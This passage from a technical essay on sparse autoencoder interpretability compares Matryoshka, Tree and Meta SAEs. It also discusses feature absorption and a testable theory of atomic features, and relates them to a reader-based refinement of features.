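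These measurements are evidence against the idea that larger SAEs move towards coordinate features. They can't show whether splitting eventually stops, because the comparison covers only three SAE sizes, all trained on the same amount of data. The tests also cover only concepts with reliable labels, a small fraction of what the latents represent. People chose the first-letter distinction, so a low absorption score shows that a latent matches it, not that any reader uses it.

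### The Matryoshka loss

Matryoshka SAEs try to preserve the general latents as the dictionary grows. Bussmann and colleagues developed the design, and Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, arrived at it independently at about the same time. The latents have a fixed order, and the researcher picks several prefix sizes m. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{m}c_m\,\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2+\lambda\,S(f)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

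where D is the set of training activations, x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and c_m is the weight of that reconstruction. The auxiliary term 𝓛_aux revives latents that have stopped firing. Peter and Søgaard apply the sparsity term only to the full list of latents.

This changes whether absorption lowers the loss. Suppose the first prefix contains the general latent p, of length 1, and the specific latents come later. If the general latent doesn't fire on the special word p + αr, the SAE avoids a penalty of λ, but the first prefix reconstructs nothing, which adds c₁(1 + α²) to the loss. If the general latent fires, the first prefix's error adds only c₁α². The general latent therefore keeps firing whenever c₁ > λ.

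The protection depends on where the prefixes end. If the general latent and the specific one fall in the same prefix, the specific latent can absorb the special word without worsening any reconstruction, just as in an ordinary SAE. This may be part of why SAEBench still found slight degradation with size.

In the worked example, a Matryoshka SAE with a first prefix of one latent would learn (1, 0, 0) as that latent's direction. Later latents would add the four differences, which are ±0.3 along coordinate 2 or coordinate 3. Each difference reduces the squared error by 0.09 when it occurs, so the SAE includes all four if λ is below 0.09 and none if it is above. Zhang and colleagues give the same threshold, α², for Matryoshka SAEs whose smallest level is fixed to the parent direction. No setting of λ keeps coordinate 2 and drops coordinate 3, because the loss at every level measures reconstruction,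 to which both coordinates contribute equally.

Matryoshka SAEs thus fix a fault in how ordinary SAEs organise general and specific features, but they don't use the information that separates features of the model from features of the activations. In SAEBench, they were the best type on five of eight measures at typical sparsity, but they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs and were often not superior with more than 200 active latents. Their advantage in removing unwanted associations didn't appear in Pythia 160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model representing the concepts less well.

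Peter and Søgaard tested a simpler way to get nested dictionaries. They sorted an ordinary SAE's latents by mean squared activation and cut the list at the desired size. On layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, with prefixes of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations better than the sorted SAE at every size they compared, but the sorted SAE's latents were easier to interpret.

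The third prediction can be assessed partly by how consistently Matryoshka latents recur across runs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the loss does not guarantee the same features in different runs. They tried to find a stable core of features by repeatedly training a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. After each round, they scored the most general latents by their effect on the model's next-token loss and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They copied the encoder directions of these latents into the next round, froze them, and reinitialised everything else.

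The last two of seven rounds had 197 core latents in common. These directions remained useful when the decoder and the other latents started afresh, but the overlap doesn't measure agreement between independent runs, because each round inherited its core directions from the one before. The selection rule may be more interesting for the refinement, since it ranks latents by their downstream effects instead of by reconstruction. It still combines all the readers into one number, the final loss, so it could discard a latent that matters greatly to one head but rarely changes the prediction.

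### One chain or many

The levels of a Matryoshka SAE form a chain, since each level contains all the latents of the one before. The researcher sets the sizes of the levels, and the reconstruction loss determines which latents come first. Common and strong features therefore tend to come early, regardless of how the readers use them.

Each subset of the readers has its own common refinement, and adding readers to the subset either makes the refinement finer or leaves it unchanged. These refinements are only partially ordered, because two subsets can have refinements where neither is finer than the other. Together they form a lattice, meaning that any two have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound within the family.

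In the three-bit example, reader A uses bits 1 and 2 and reader B uses bits 2 and 3. The family has four partitions: the trivial partition with one class, the four classes of A, the four classes of B, and the eight cells of both together. Starting with A gives a chain of one, four and eight classes, and starting with B gives the same sizes but a different middle level. Neither chain has a level for bit 2 alone, although both readers use it. That level would be the common coarsening of A and B, which is not the refinement of any subset of the readers.

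Every order of adding readers ends at the same full refinement, so only the intermediate levels depend on the order. The 12 query maps of one GPT-2 small layer have 4,096 subsets and about 479 million possible orders. One could add the readers in a meaningful order, such as by depth, and train one Matryoshka level for each group of readers. The levels would then show which features the next layer needs, which further ones the layer after it needs, and so on. Grouping the readers differently would give levels with a different meaning, and none of the resulting chains would be more canonical than the others.

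*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chain with a tree. Each latent above the first level has one parent and can fire only when that parent fires. The loss trains each level, together with all earlier levels, to reconstruct the activation. During training, the method periodically reassigns inactive latents to parents whose inputs the SAE reconstructs poorly.

Earlier work usually identified parent and child latents by activation coverage, which calls one latent the parent of another if it fires on nearly all the inputs where the other fires. This criterion can link unrelated latents. For example, a latent that fires on about 20% of all tokens and has no clear meaning counted as the parent of many others. A latent for times such as "today" and "morning" also counted as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words.

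Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs where the child fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the probe's. The political latent fails this test, while two genuine subdivisions of the time latent pass. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs learn significantly more coherent parent–child pairs than earlier SAE types and remain competitive on standard benchmarks.

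A tree suits a concept with mutually exclusive subtypes, but it handles independent attributes badly. Suppose text can be in any of 10 languages and on any of 20 topics, and readers use the two separately. A tree that splits first by language needs 10 language latents and 200 topic latents, with the topic "sport" repeated under each language. A tree that splits first by topic needs 20 topic latents and 200 language latents. The refinement has 30 coordinate features and doesn't put one attribute above the other. The two trees correspond to the two orders of adding a language reader and a topic reader, and the choice between them gives no information about the network.

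### Atomic features defined without readers

Several 2026 papers define atomic features from the activations or from human concepts. If one of these definitions works, it would be simpler to apply than the refinement because it doesn't depend on readers.

In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) uses a meta-SAE as a training signal. A latent counts as more atomic the harder it is to reconstruct its decoder direction from a few entries of a small second dictionary. Levinson trained both dictionaries together, alternately updating the small one to reconstruct the latents' directions and penalising the main SAE for directions that were easy to reconstruct. The main SAE had 20,480 latents on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, and the small dictionary had 1,800.

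The best setting reduced the average co-occurrence between latents by 7.5%, far more than the variation among four ordinary SAEs. It raised the average score for verbal descriptions from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of the matched latents scored higher than their counterparts, so the gain was small. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, and the strongest penalty increased co-occurrence. Descriptions also scored higher in tests on Gemma 2 9B, though those tests were less conclusive.

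Joint training sometimes split features further. An ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while joint training gave separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". Readers probably treat these uses differently, so the refinement would likely contain the same split. The two definitions would differ when a neuron reads the sum of two other directions. Levinson's penalty pushes the SAE away from that sum, while the readers' pooled dictionary includes it.

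Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, want a dictionary to serve explanation, so each unit should correspond to exactly one concept that a person could use. They derive five requirements from this: no redundant units, no missing concepts, one concept per unit, no dead units, and few active units per input. A dictionary with too few units must omit or mix concepts, and one with too many must contain duplicate or dead units. The right size is therefore the number of concepts, which depends on how fine an explanation one wants. The readers could determine such a number without reference to a person's purposes, although the features they define might be hard to name.

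Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents responsible for the largest share of the total activation were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than others. This pattern is not visible in averages that count every latent equally. They also state that their requirements are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which depends on whether later layers recruit the features. Their framework leaves that question open, and the refinement is meant to answer it.

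Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose the most direct rival to the refinement in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a non-negative combination of at most K directions from a list of M atoms, and that any 2K directions in the list are far from linearly dependent. If the inputs also use every combination of K atoms in sufficiently varied proportions, the list is unique in a strong sense. Every exact dictionary then needs at least K active directions on some input, and one with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K. If K is 20, for example, a dictionary with M − 1 directions needs at least 40 active directions on some input.

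They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree by itself, which takes a second word for the absence of a pavement. The vocabulary is then no smaller than one with separate words for tree and pavement.

The theorem's assumptions limit how much of the problem it solves. It assumes that inputs use every combination of atoms, but a text is rarely in French and Japanese at once. The red and blue squares and circles also violate this assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out a dictionary of objects in that example. The condition on linear dependence excludes any list that contains e₁, e₂ and e₁ + e₂ if two or more atoms can be active together. This theory and the pooled dictionary therefore can't both be right about a network whose readers use all three.

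Peng and colleagues also prove that, if the training data are suitably varied and the number of active latents is right, a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms finds a subset of them, and a larger one finds more, starting with those most common in the data. A feature found at one size should then persist at larger sizes. A similar result covers hierarchies, where a general feature that disappears when it splits should return in a still larger SAE.

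They tested these predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on the outputs of two embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches at every larger size. SAEs trained on different data shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. In three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, recovery at every level was highest at the two largest sizes, about 65,000 and 131,000 latents. In some cases, recovery of the general features fell and then rose as the SAEs grew.

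This is the best evidence that splitting can end without any help from readers. In SAEBench, by contrast, absorption worsened as SAEs grew to 65,000 latents. The two studies differ in their models, measures and choice of sparsity, and the largest SAEs in SAEBench's comparison are about the size at which Peng and colleagues find the best recovery.

The evidence is also hard to apply to the refinement because the embeddings are a model's output. No later layer reads them, so a persistent feature there can only be a feature of the activations. In the worked example, coordinate 3 would be as much an atom as coordinate 2 if it varied as much and as often. To make a comparison possible, one could repeat the experiment on the residual stream of a language model, apply the split test to the features that persist at every size, and count how many differ from their neighbours for at least one reader.
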